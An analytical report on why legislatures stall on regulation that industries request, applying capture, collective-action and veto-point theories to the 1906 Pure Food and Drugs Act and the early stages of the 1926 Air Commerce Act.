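# Why legislatures stall when an industry itself asks to be regulated

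## Why an industry asks to be regulated and where its bill can stop

Product regulation sets binding rules for how firms may make, test, label or sell their products. Firms usually resist new rules because compliance costs money and limits their choices, but leading producers sometimes ask for rules on their own product. In the United States, some makers of food, aircraft, cigarettes, industrial chemicals, eggs and synthetic DNA have done so, and since 2023 several developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have too.

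The US Congress has often taken years, and in some cases decades, over bills that the industry itself wanted, and some have never become law. Such bills ought to be easy to pass, because the people with the most money at stake have dropped their objection and legislators who favour regulation presumably never had one. Economists understand fairly well why a firm might ask to be regulated, but it is less clear why the request so often fails to produce a law. Possible explanations are that nobody in the industry will pay for the campaign, that committees and agencies fight over the subject, that lawmakers doubt the industry's good faith, or that they don't know enough to write the rule.

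### What counts as a request

Companies often praise regulation in general terms, which commits them to nothing. To compare cases, this report uses *request* more narrowly, to mean a public, documented call by leading producers or their trade body for a binding rule on their own product. A general request asks for "regulation" or "clear rules". A specific one gives lawmakers something they can vote on or later hold the firm to, such as the text of a bill, testimony supporting it, or a statement that the firm accepts a named agency as enforcer. Industries can produce such a text. Interest groups help legislators draft bills and give them model bills to introduce, according to *IG Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage*, a paper on lobbying at the different stages of lawmaking. So when an industry has asked for regulation for years without ever backing a text, either its members can't agree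 on one or they would rather not have one.

*Yes, some companies actually want to be regulated*, an Axios list from December 2018, includes a range of requests. Microsoft wanted the law to require notice from anyone using facial recognition and a court order for ongoing surveillance with it. Cryptocurrency firms wanted regulators to declare which digital assets were securities. Carmakers and drone companies partly wanted permission. Federal law barred self-driving cars without steering wheels, and Amazon could not deliver parcels by drone until the aviation regulator allowed flights beyond the operator's line of sight. When a firm needs a rule before it can do business at all, its support for that rule is poor evidence that it would accept limits on a product already on sale.

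*Delay* is the time from the first documented request to enactment. The time since the first bill is a separate figure, because lawmakers sometimes introduce a bill long before any producer supports one or long after producers first ask.

### Motives for asking

Some firms ask to be regulated because their customers or neighbours are nervous. Drone makers supported remote identification, which lets officials spot rogue devices, to calm worries about security. According to Axios, large oil and gas companies that wanted federal limits on methane hoped for a "social license" to keep selling a fossil fuel. In both cases, a government rule can reassure people who would not be reassured by a company's own promise.

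Firms also worry about careless competitors. A firm that pays for safety loses sales to one that does not, and an accident at the less careful firm can frighten buyers away from both. A binding standard makes both firms pay for safety. It also gives the careful firm a way to act against a competitor that breaks the rules. In their study of product standards, Plambeck and Taylor (2015) point out that firms have an incentive to test competitors' products for violations, because a proven violation can get the product blocked from sale.

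Differing state laws can also lead an industry to ask for federal regulation. A company that sells nationally has to follow all of them, and it may ask Congress for *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. A *federal floor* is a national minimum standard that states may exceed, so state laws can still differ. A *federal ceiling* is a national standard that states may not exceed. A company that mainly wants uniformity will want the ceiling, and may care about that more than about how strict the standard is. *A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that Meta supports a federal law on children's apps because one federal law, even a costly one, means less litigation and uncertainty than many state laws. The post allows that harming competitors "might still be a reason".

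A company that sells a controversial technology may also prefer the government to set the limits, because the company can then defend itself against liability claims in court by showing that it stayed within them.

The least flattering motive is *raising rivals' costs*, which means supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) observes that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. The paper's condition for profit is that the rule raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises that firm's average cost.

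A rule that costs every firm the same amount can help large firms by driving out small ones. Suppose a rule costs each firm $10 million a year. That is 0.2% of sales for a firm with $5 billion in annual sales, but 20% for a firm with $50 million, which few businesses could survive. If enough small firms close that prices rise by 1%, and the large firm sells as much as before, it takes in another $50 million a year. After paying the $10 million, it is $40 million better off than it was without the rule.

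Regulation does sometimes burden small firms more than large ones. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. One is the requirement that drug makers prove a new drug safe and effective, which established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The other is the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. Neither example proves that large firms asked for the rule for that reason. A single company can also have mixed motives, as Philip Morris did when it backed federal regulation of cigarettes while leading the cigarette market.

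### Acquired regulation, bootleggers and Baptists

Peltzman was commenting on the best-known theory in this area, by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Cash is less attractive than it looks because it draws in new firms that share it. His evidence for the theory was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where a long average rail haul meant that trucks took less business from the railroads.

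Stigler's theory became identified with *regulatory capture*, in which an industry steers its regulation towards its own interests. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. His famous sentence is also too strong, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

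Stigler's article also describes limits on what an industry can get. Without them, a request from an industry would almost guarantee success, and the long delays would be very hard to explain. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. A big company that asks for a rule to burden small rivals may therefore get one that exempts them. Public procedure also adds expense and delay, and powerful outsiders get a say once the matter is political.

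In the 1970s, Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability. He expected industry to welcome his attacks on expensive rules, but some of the industry people he met feared that he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle 1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors are closed that day. Politicians get a respectable public reason for the laws from the Baptists and resources from the bootleggers. Yandle thought that private interests gain most from regulation when a broad public concern can justify it.

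Yandle called the idea a "crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), but it helps explain why these bills stall. An industry's request supplies only the bootleggers, and the bill still needs Baptists. In the Sunday-closing story, the Baptists need not notice whom they are helping. When an industry asks publicly for regulation, consumer or safety groups that might have championed the bill can see whom they would be helping and start to wonder what is wrong with it.

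### Who pays for the campaign

Getting a law passed takes staff, lawyers, testimony and years of attention, and every firm in the industry benefits, including those that didn't help. This is a *collective action problem*: a group would gain from a result, but no member gains enough to justify pursuing it alone. The idea comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose, in another invented example, that a law would be worth $100 million to an industry of 100 equal firms, and the campaign for it costs $5 million. Each firm would gain only $1 million, so none will pay the $5 million, and each would like the others to. If one firm instead had 40% of the market, it would gain $40 million and would pay for the whole campaign if it had to. In Olson's notation, a member will act alone if F > C/V, where F is its share of the group's gain, C is the cost and V is the total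 gain. Here C/V is 5%, so any firm with more than 5% of the gain has reason to act.

Even the big firm will campaign less than the industry as a whole would want. It gets only 40% of the benefit, so it stops once another dollar of campaigning brings the industry less than $2.50. The other firms benefit without paying, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Trade associations show the same pattern. In almost half of them, a handful of members bore nearly half the cost, according to figures Olson quotes from the political scientist V. O. Key.

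According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organise better than scattered consumers. But a law's opponents can also be compact, and Stigler expected that if they found it worthwhile to act jointly, they would "weaken, delay, or prevent" a law that would hurt them. He found slight evidence of this in the dates when states began to license occupations. Veterinarians were the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and the states with the most livestock relative to their rural population began licensing veterinarians later. Stigler admitted that his licensing statistics were weak overall, but this is a rare measurement of delay.

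Later research also suggests that opponents have an advantage. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports an analysis of the 2009 climate bill, which found that firms that stood to lose lobbied significantly more effectively than firms that stood to gain. A literature review, *Informational Lobbying*, puts 70% confidence on the general claim that a dollar spent against a proposal has more effect than a dollar spent for it.

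Money alone seems to have little effect on whether lobbying succeeds. Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy* (2013) describes a survey of nearly 800 lobbyists on 77 issues, which found that larger budgets did not directly bring success. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007) describes a campaign to repeal a 3% federal tax on telephone bills. The repeal failed in Congress even though the coalition was broad, bipartisan and well connected, the cause was sure to be popular, and no one actively opposed it. Most of the relief came instead from the tax authority, which agreed to stop collecting much of the tax. This is a discouraging precedent for an industry that asks to be regulated, since its bill could also fail without active opposition.

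### The route of a bill through Congress

Congress has many *veto points*, stages at which one person or body can stop a bill, and this helps explain the telephone coalition's trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) sets out the usual route a bill takes.

Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill. The bill then goes to a committee based on *committee jurisdiction*, a committee's right to handle bills on a given subject. In the House, the Speaker sends it to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it and names one as primary, though most bills go to only one committee. The Senate nearly always sends a bill to the one committee that handles its main subject. Every committee receives far more bills than it can study, and the chair decides which get attention. The chair may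 hold a hearing, but the more important step is the markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

A bill that clears committee goes on a calendar, but many are never brought to the floor. In the House, the majority party's leaders control floor time. They can bring up a bill under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Or they can have the Rules Committee, which generally acts on their behalf, set terms that let the bill pass by a simple majority.

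Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. Its leader can ask for unanimous consent to take up a bill, but a single senator can block that by signaling an objection, known as a hold. The alternative is a motion to proceed. Senators can filibuster both that motion and the bill itself by debating without limit, and ending each filibuster takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes, and several days. A modest bill that an industry wants and few voters have heard of probably has the votes, but it may not be worth a week of the Senate's time, so one senator's hold can stop it.

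Both chambers must then agree on identical text, by trading amendments or through a joint conference committee. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto, and Congress rarely overrides a veto. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. Otherwise the bill dies and its sponsors have to start again with a new number, often with new committee members and sometimes a new chair.

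A third invented example shows how having many stages lowers a bill's chance of becoming law. The bill must clear eight: a markup, floor time and a final vote in the House; a markup, consent to proceed and the end of debate in the Senate; agreement between the chambers; and the president's signature. If it has an 80% chance at each stage and the stages are independent, its chance of clearing all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. At 90% a stage, the chance is about 43%.

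If the $5 million campaign buys a 17% chance of passing a law that would otherwise have no chance, the expected gain for the firm with 40% of the market falls from $40 million to about $6.7 million, still slightly more than the campaign costs. But a firm would now need about 30% of the gain, rather than 5%, to act alone, and many industries have no firm that large.

In practice, a bill's success at one stage is evidence about its chances at the next, so the stages are not independent. The Congressional Research Service notes that committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority for the bill, and members typically have to accommodate the president well before the bill reaches the White House. So a bill that reaches the floor has usually passed an informal count of the votes still to come. If one fact, such as firm support from the leaders of both chambers, decided all eight stages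 together, the chance of passing them all would be 80%, the same as for a single stage. For most bills, the true figure lies somewhere between that and the figure for independent stages, and it can't be calculated from the rules.

Legislators' habit of looking ahead also makes the record of where bills died misleading. A House chair who expects a senator to place a hold on a bill may never schedule the markup. The record then shows that the bill died in a House committee, even though the chair shelved it because of the senator.

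### Four explanations for the delay

Lobbying Congress often fails, so some industries' requests for regulation may have failed for no special reason. The Progressive Policy Institute, discussing *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a book by five political scientists, reports that about 60% of lobbying achieved nothing. An explanation of delay therefore has to predict who blocked each bill, when it moved and what had changed by then.

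The collective action explanation holds that campaigning for regulation takes much more effort than asking for it, so firms testify, issue statements and then leave the campaigning to each other, while those who would lose fight hard. If this is right, there should be little sustained spending behind the request, and the bill should move once a dominant firm or a well-funded trade body takes it on, or once the opponents win a concession and stop fighting. Industries with one or two giants should wait less than fragmented ones. It would be strong evidence against this explanation if a concentrated industry lobbied steadily for its own bill, met no organised opposition and still waited ten years.

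Another explanation is that bills stall because two committees, or two agencies, each want control of the subject and would rather have no law than one that gives control to the other. Committees do have a reason to want control. Yandle cites research by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran in which the conduct of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and antitrust agency, followed the political makeup of the committees that oversaw it. Signs of a jurisdiction fight would be rival bills from different committees, an open dispute over which agency enforces the law, and quick movement after leaders settle the question. Most House bills go to one committee, so this explanation first requires evidence that jurisdiction was divided. The explanation is weaker if a bill's only committee approved it and it then died on the floor. Disputes over preemption are also about who governs, but they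 are between the federal government and the states, and a case can involve one kind of dispute without the other.

Doubts about the industry's sincerity could stop a bill even with the money and the committees in place. Lawmakers and advocacy groups may suspect that the firms want to burden rivals, wipe out stricter state laws or look responsible while nothing happens. In 2018, when General Motors proposed a national programme to increase sales of electric cars, environmentalists called the plan a distraction from the company's support for weaker emissions rules. A firm that asks for rules in general but lobbies against each actual bill gives people good reason to doubt it. To test whether suspicion changed votes, one would look for people who usually support regulation but opposed the bill and gave the industry's backing as a reason, and for progress after the firms accepted a term that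 clearly hurt their interests. If the people who blocked the bill opposed all regulation and never questioned anyone's motives, suspicion does not explain that case.

The last possible explanation is that legislators lack expertise. They cannot write a rule for something they do not understand, so they wait or refer the question for study. Much of Congress's knowledge is in its standing committees, whose members often serve for many years, so this problem should be worst for new products. If the explanation is right, drafts should stall over technical definitions, and a law should follow soon after an agency or scientific body works out a usable standard. The clearest evidence against it would be a detailed, workable bill that sat untouched for years. The industry can lend its own experts, but a legislature that doubts the industry's motives will hesitate to use them, and it is then hard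 to tell whether distrust or lack of expertise caused the delay.

A *focusing event*, a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue up the legislative agenda, makes all four explanations harder to test. Van Doren and Firey (2017), editors of a magazine on regulation, trace the Sarbanes-Oxley corporate governance act of 2002 to the accounting scandals just before it, and Dodd-Frank to the financial crisis. After a disaster, the public supplies pressure that no firm would pay for, committee chairs take a political risk if they defend their jurisdiction, and few people ask who wanted the bill first. A law passed then is compatible with any of the four. The years before the disaster provide better evidence, because the industry had already made its request and particular people were deciding not to act on it.

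## Food and drugs in the United States, 1879 to 1906

American businesses had been asking Congress for about 25 years for a law against adulterated food (food cheapened with inferior or impure ingredients) when a series of press scandals forced Congress to act in 1905 and 1906. The first broad bill dates from 1879, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drugs Act on 30 June 1906. For most of the 27 years in between, no scandal was large enough to obscure why Congress did not act.

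### Who asked for a law

The earliest organised request came from the grocery trade. In *The Long Struggle for the Law*, the historian James Harvey Young writes that a wholesale grocer funded a competition in 1879 for the best draft of a food law, at the urging of his brother-in-law, a trade paper editor. Entries went to the National Board of Trade, and an English food analyst won by adapting Britain's 1875 law. The Board's committee revised the draft, and a Connecticut congressman introduced it in 1881, 25 years before the 1906 law passed.

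Congress had a usable draft bill almost from the start, modelled on a law already in force in Britain. So a lack of expertise can't explain much of the delay, although scientists disagreed in hearings about whether preservatives and some other new ingredients were harmful.

Honest producers wanted a law because they were losing sales to cheap goods that shoppers could not tell from their own. Young describes a "strawberry jam" made of apple scraps, glucose, coal-tar dye and timothy seeds. Franklin MacVeagh, a former wholesale grocer, wrote to Representative James Mann of Illinois about dealers who branded Wisconsin cheese as New York cheese, which had a better market rating. In the letter, which the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center quotes, he called this "very difficult competition" for cheese houses that used honest brands.

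Firms also complained about state laws. Nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900, and the standards differed. "We have to manufacture differently for each state," a jam maker said. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) quotes a director of a large Chicago wholesaler, who told a Senate inquiry at the turn of the century that the city's merchants and manufacturers had been "clamoring for a national pure-food law" for ten years. Some firms hoped that a federal law would displace the stricter state ones. The bill under discussion in 1898 was unlikely to do that, because it left alone trade within a state and the states' own police powers, as extracts printed that year in *For Pure Food* show.

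Exporters wanted regulation because Germany and France had turned away American meat. Congress responded in 1890 and 1891 with federal inspection of meat for export. The big Chicago packers supported the 1891 law because it helped them sell abroad, even though local butchers and cattlemen wanted the same law to use against the packers. Wood (1985), in *The Strategic Use of Public Policy*, concludes from documents of the period that many food and drug manufacturers worked to pass the 1906 Act, both to gain on domestic competitors and to expand their interstate and foreign markets.

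### How far the bills got

The historian Thomas Bailey counted 190 measures to protect buyers of food and drugs between January 1879 and June 1906. According to Regier (1933), in *The Struggle for Federal Food and Drugs Legislation*, eight became law, six passed only the House and three only the Senate. Committees reported another 23 favourably and nine adversely. The remaining 141, about three-quarters of the total, went no further after introduction. Swann (2006), in *How Chemists Pushed for Consumer Protection*, gives a lower figure of about a hundred bills, perhaps because Bailey also counted narrow measures on single products such as cheese, lard and tea.

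Bailey found that Congress regulated imported food fairly readily and exported food less readily, and that a ban on adulterated food in interstate trade was by far the hardest to pass. This makes sense if producers were blocking the bills, since foreign producers had no congressman, while a general bill affected producers in every congressional district. Congress could also act for one group of producers against another. In 1886 it taxed oleomargarine, a cheap butter substitute, at two cents a pound and charged its manufacturers $600 a year, which pleased dairy farmers.

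The serious attempts at a general law went as follows.

| Years | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–91 | No action | Senator Paddock of Nebraska tried four times to get his bill considered |
| 1892 | Let the bill die | Passed a weakened version of Paddock's bill |
| 1893–1900 | Passed no broad bill | Passed no broad bill |
| 1901–03 | Passed a bill | Refused to take it up, 32 to 28 |
| 1903–05 | Passed a bill, 201 to 68 | Debated it but never voted |
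| 1905–06 | Passed the Act, 241 to 17 | Passed the Act, 63 to 4 |

Regier says there "seemed to be an understanding" that when one chamber passed a bill the other would block it. He cites the autobiography of Harvey Wiley, the law's chief campaigner, so the claim may partly reflect Wiley's grievance, though the table is consistent with it. Congress was open to some health legislation in these years. In 1902 it passed a law on the safety of vaccines and serums, as the economist Marc Law notes in an overview of American food and drug regulation.

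### Producers against producers

Wholesale grocers, druggists, boards of trade and farm organisations supported Paddock's bill. Its keenest backers were corn and hog producers, whose lard was competing with a cheaper lard that contained cottonseed oil. Cottonseed oil producers therefore opposed the bill, and their representatives stopped it in the House.

Baking powder caused the same trouble. The older kind used cream of tartar and the newer, cheaper kind used alum. Makers of each kind called the other dangerous, and the cream of tartar firms wanted a bill worded to put alum at a disadvantage. According to a historian quoted by Law and Libecap, by 1900 one camp or the other would oppose a bill "no matter how the bill was phrased".

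The whiskey dispute lasted longest. Distillers in Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania made straight whiskey, which they aged in wood. Firms in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio sold cheaper blended or "rectified" whiskey, some of which was alcohol with added colour and flavour. As early as 1881, Edmund Taylor, a Kentucky bourbon maker, got the state's distillers' association to ask the federal tax commissioner for protection from "new process" whiskies (High and Coppin, 1988, *Wiley and the Whiskey Industry*). Later pure food bills required labels on blends to show their contents. The blenders' trade body, the National Wholesale Liquor Dealers' Association, objected that this would expose trade secrets. Senator McCumber of North Dakota, one of the managers of the pure food bill, said in 1906 that the blenders had boasted of stopping the bill single-handed in the two previous Congresses.

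Food manufacturers also divided over chemical preservatives. Those who used them expected an unfriendly regulator, with some reason. In 1902 Wiley, the chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, began feeding measured doses of borax, formaldehyde and other preservatives to volunteers, whom reporters named the "Poison Squad". In February 1906 Senator Money of Mississippi offered a substitute bill that the secretary of the National Food Manufacturers' Association had drafted, and three hundred food manufacturers approved of it. Both sides could truthfully say that industry wanted a law, but McCumber objected that the substitute would interfere with state laws, give manufacturers undue protection and leave out patent medicines.

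Wiley had tried to get these groups to agree before they reached Congress. The first National Pure Food Congress met in Washington from 2 to 5 March 1898 with about 400 delegates, who petitioned lawmakers on behalf of 21 national organisations and more than 150 state and local ones. Millers, brewers, candy makers, beekeepers, grocers and proprietary medicine manufacturers took part in this congress and its two successors, along with state officials, chemists and temperance campaigners. By 1900 the delegates had made a good deal of progress, but they could not settle the disputes between producers of butter and margarine, cream of tartar and alum, or straight and blended whiskey.

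Businesses kept sending drafts, witnesses and delegates for a quarter of a century, so free riding, the core of the collective action problem, does not describe them very well. They struggled because their opponents were businesses too, often concentrated in a few states, and each side wanted a text that would hurt the other. Stigler's remark that compact opponents can delay a law fits the case better than Olson's account of a group that will not pay for its own campaign.

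### Patent medicines

Patent medicines were branded remedies sold directly to the public, usually with secret ingredients. Early drafts of the bill, which came from business, had worried their makers little. Then the American Medical Association and temperance groups pressed for controls on the remedies, because many contained alcohol or narcotics. Law and Libecap point out that doctors also stood to lose patients to them. The added clauses attracted new supporters to the bill but turned the drug trade against it. The makers' trade body, the Proprietary Association, warned that a broad definition of drugs "would practically destroy the sale of proprietary remedies".

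The association had unusual influence over newspapers, which depended partly on its members' advertising. Its president, F. J. Cheney, put a clause in his advertising contracts that voided them if the newspaper's state banned the manufacture or sale of patent medicines. This gave publishers a direct financial reason to oppose state laws. Wiley estimated that patent medicine advertising brought the press $100 million a year, while the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams thought Americans spent $75 million on the medicines themselves. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both indicate a large business.

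### Objections in Congress

Those who openly opposed a federal food law mostly objected on constitutional grounds. Southern Democrats argued that protecting health fell under the states' police power and that a federal law would invade it. One Georgia congressman said the federal government "was not created for the purpose of cutting your toe nails or corns". The four senators who voted against the final bill, from Georgia, Texas, Louisiana and South Carolina, all gave constitutional reasons. They may well have been sincere, but cotton states also had cottonseed oil to protect, which was another reason to vote no.

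Supporters replied that states could not do the job alone. The courts had ruled that local food laws did not apply to goods that arrived from another state in an "original and unbroken package". Some state food officials still opposed a federal law because they feared for their own jobs and suspected that Wiley was too close to certain manufacturers. This dispute over who should govern was between the federal government and the states. There is little sign that rival committees of Congress were fighting for control of the bill.

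Resistance in the Senate was quieter. Supporters had great difficulty getting the bill called up. Other senators said more pressing business came first, or agreed with the principle but disliked the drafting. In 1903 supporters forced a vote on taking up the House bill and lost by four votes. Regier dates the vote to 25 February, while Law and Libecap date it to 3 March, the day before that Congress expired. On either date, a win would have left little time to pass the bill.

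Nelson Aldrich of Rhode Island, the Republican leader in the Senate, had long opposed the bill but rarely did so openly. Regier also lists Foraker and Hanna of Ohio and Cullum of Illinois, whose states made blended whiskey, among the objectors. He thinks such senators feared the businesses they depended on for re-election. This is plausible, but much of the testimony about their motives comes from Wiley and McCumber, and senators who block a bill by not scheduling it leave few speeches to check.

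### What changed in 1905 and 1906

In October 1905 *Collier's* magazine began "The Great American Fraud", a series by Adams on patent medicines. He compared the makers' promises with chemical analyses. Liquozone, which its sellers advertised for 37 kinds of disease, was nearly 99% water with a little acid. Peruna was 28% alcohol. Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry supplied analyses to the groups campaigning for a law, and doctors circulated the articles. Women's clubs and other consumers sent Congress many petitions.

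On 5 December 1905 Roosevelt asked Congress for legislation. Senator Heyburn of Idaho reintroduced his bill that month, and the Senate took it up on 10 January. Aldrich now had to argue in public, and asked whether Congress should tell people what to eat and drink. The Senate passed the bill on 21 February 1906.

The patent medicine articles and the president's message explain the Senate vote better than Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which usually gets the credit for the law. The novel came out as a book only that same month. Some people had read it as a serial in the newspaper *Appeal to Reason*, where it ran in 1905 (Library of Congress, 2024), but Senator Beveridge of Indiana, who later wrote the meat inspection bill, did not read it until March.

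The novel mattered much more in the House, where the bill sat for four months. Sinclair wanted readers to care about immigrant workers in the Chicago packinghouses, but they noticed the diseased meat. Roosevelt sent his own investigators, who confirmed the filth. On 25 May the Senate attached Beveridge's amendment to the annual agricultural spending bill without debate. The amendment required inspection of animals before and after slaughter, clean plants and a date on canned meat, and it made the packers pay for the inspectors.

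The meatpackers at first fought federal inspection. They prompted more than a thousand telegrams begging Roosevelt not to publish his investigators' report, but he sent the first part to the House on 4 June. By then meat sales had fallen by more than half, and the scandal had reached European buyers. The packers concluded that only government inspection could bring customers back, and they came out in favour of it, provided that they did not have to pay for it or print the date on their products. The House accepted both conditions and set aside $3 million of public money for inspection. Some senators made bitter speeches, and McCumber said of the result, "We have met the enemy and we are theirs", but the Senate accepted the House's terms on 29 June.

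The meat packers got a law within weeks of asking for it. The public was frightened, the industry had a few large firms that could act together, and Congress was willing to pay the cost.

The food and drug bill benefited from the same crisis. When House leaders seemed ready to let it lapse again, Roosevelt called in the Speaker and insisted on floor time. The House passed it on 23 June, and Roosevelt signed it and the Meat Inspection Act a week later.

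### The evidence from two Senate votes

Law and Libecap used this history to test three theories of why federal regulation arose. The public interest theory is that consumers could not judge what was in their food and needed an expert to do it. The capture theory, which they take from Stigler and others, is that firms wanted regulation to hold back their competitors. The third theory is that regulation came about because officials wanted bigger agencies and journalists wanted more readers.

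Few recorded votes exist to test them on. The economists found two in the Senate: the refusal to take up the bill in 1903 and its final passage in February 1906. For each vote, they ran a probit regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of a yes vote when the others stay fixed. The factors included the state's output of patent medicines, its number of physicians, the type of whiskey it made, its food manufacturers, and the strength of its reform groups, measured partly by dues paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union. They also controlled for each senator's party and ideology.

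Producers clearly influenced the 1903 vote. An extra dollar of patent medicine output per resident lowered the chance of a yes vote by about 14 percentage points. Representing a blended whiskey state lowered it by 13 points, and representing a straight whiskey state raised it by 42. The reform groups had no statistically significant effect. By 1906 the patent medicine and blended whiskey effects were no longer statistically significant, and temperance dues had become a strong predictor. A yes vote was an estimated 15 points more likely from a state whose dues were one standard deviation above the average. Representing a straight whiskey state still raised the chance by 39 points, and states with more physicians were now more likely to vote yes too.

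Law and Libecap interpret this history as support for all three theories, with press coverage determining when the act passed. Scandal gave scattered consumers a reason to organise and made opposition politically risky for the senators who had been protecting producers.

I would put less weight on the numbers than on the story.

The three blended whiskey states had only six senators between them, and the four straight whiskey states had eight. Another problem is that only four senators voted no in 1906. The study reports a yes share of 71% that year, which matches 63 of 89 senators, so it evidently combined the four no votes with the 22 senators who did not vote. The 1906 results therefore mostly reflect who was absent. Some of the absent senators may have been avoiding a vote that had become dangerous, which would fit Law and Libecap's argument, but others may have been out of town.

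The same regressions do not clearly support the historian Gabriel Kolko's claim that large national food manufacturers wanted the law because it would burden small local ones. Having a large food manufacturer in the state made no significant difference to either vote. The measure is crude, though, because about half the states had such a manufacturer.

### Producers or the public

Barkan (1985), in *Industry invites regulation*, attributes the law's passage in 1906 to an "unprecedented convergence" of consumer, scientific and industrial support. Barkan argues that most industries even planned for the law, hoping it would make their products competitive again in weak markets at home and abroad. Producers did support regulation, but they had already done so in 1881, in 1892 and in the hearings at the turn of the century. The convergence was also incomplete, since the whiskey blenders were still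 fighting the bill in 1906 and 300 food manufacturers backed a rival one. The meat packers were the clearest example of an industry that changed its position, and they did so because of the scandal.

Wiley's ambition does not easily explain the timing either. Coppin and High argue in *The Politics of Purity* that he was secretly allied with firms that would benefit from regulation, and that he wanted the law in order to build up his bureau. His letters from 1904 to 1906 do show straight whiskey makers coming to support his bill, and he accepted gifts of whiskey during the campaign. Swann, the historian of the Food and Drug Administration, is more favorable, crediting him with holding together a coalition of women's clubs, state officials, doctors and pharmacists. Wiley could have been both sincere about food and ambitious for his bureau. But he had been in Washington since 1883, and his chemistry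 did not have a large audience until 1905.

Public outrage determined when the law passed, but producers, farm-state members and reformers had already built support for it in Congress. The House had passed a bill twice before the *Collier's* series began, and in 1903 a switch of three votes would have brought it before the Senate. Without the scandals, a law might have come a few years later, but the producers showed no sign that they were about to settle their differences.

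### What the law's backers gained

The Act banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from interstate trade. Labels had to show the amount of 11 dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, morphine and cocaine. Makers of wholesome foods could keep their formulas secret. The final text omitted a House provision for official food standards.

Wiley's bureau enforced the 1906 act, and at first he tried to favour straight whiskey and foods without preservatives, according to Coppin and High. Their producers did not benefit for long, because Roosevelt set up a board of outside chemists to review Wiley's decisions, and Wiley left in 1912. Law and Libecap describe his successors as professional officials without close ties to these producers. The producers who had hoped to hold back cheaper substitutes never controlled the agency, and the substitutes stayed on sale. Other manufacturers did better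 than they had expected, because the bureau gave them technical advice on improving their products.

The Act disappointed consumers on patent medicines, the product that had angered them most. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended it the next year, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller intended fraud, which was difficult. Fines were often little more than $50, and one chief chemist complained that some firms treated them as a licence fee. Law and Libecap think the Bureau of Chemistry was perhaps the only group to get a lasting benefit from the Act, and even the bureau remained small until the late 1930s.

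## Civil aviation, 1918 to 1926

American aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal rules in June 1921 and got them on 20 May 1926, when President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act. Their industry was tiny compared with the food trade, and its members agreed far more closely on their goal, a federal office to license pilots and inspect aircraft. They faced no opponent comparable to the whiskey blenders. Congress still took almost five years, and most of the argument was over who should govern flying.

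### Why the industry wanted licences

After the First World War the government sold thousands of surplus military aircraft, and discharged pilots toured the country in them, performing stunts and selling rides. These barnstormers flew without licences, often in badly maintained machines, and navigated by road maps and railway tracks (Johnson, *Taking Off*, 2011). Nobody checked new designs either, so a buyer might discover a flaw only in the air. By the mid-1920s many towns had banned flying circuses.

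The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade body, counted the accidents of 1922. About 1,200 civilian aircraft were flying that year, half of them operated by established companies. TIME's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies* reported that those companies had 12 accidents, which injured seven people, while itinerant pilots had 122, which injured 100. If the itinerants flew the other half of the aircraft, they had about 20 accidents per 100 aircraft, compared with two for the companies. The trade body had an obvious interest in the contrast, and the figures are not adjusted for how many hours each group flew.

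Professional flying was dangerous too. The Post Office had run an air mail service since 1918, and Johnson, citing the historian David Courtwright, reports that only eight of the first 40 pilots it hired were alive eight years later. A licence could not protect a pilot from fog or from the dangers of flying at night over unlit country.

Newsreels showed the barnstormers' crashes, and careful firms lost business as a result. Most Americans thought of flying as a dangerous entertainment. In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, the archivist Downs lists the inability to get liability insurance among the airlines' main handicaps. Insurers presumably had little basis for pricing a policy when neither the pilot nor the aircraft had passed any test. Investors also had reason to be cautious. In February 1922, Aviation Week carried a vigilance committee's warning about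 promoters selling stock in aircraft schemes.

Manufacturers hoped that federal certificates would drive out unsafe designs and make the public trust the rest. Airlines feared that each state would write its own rules. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the federal government's research body for flight, warned of the same problem in early 1921.

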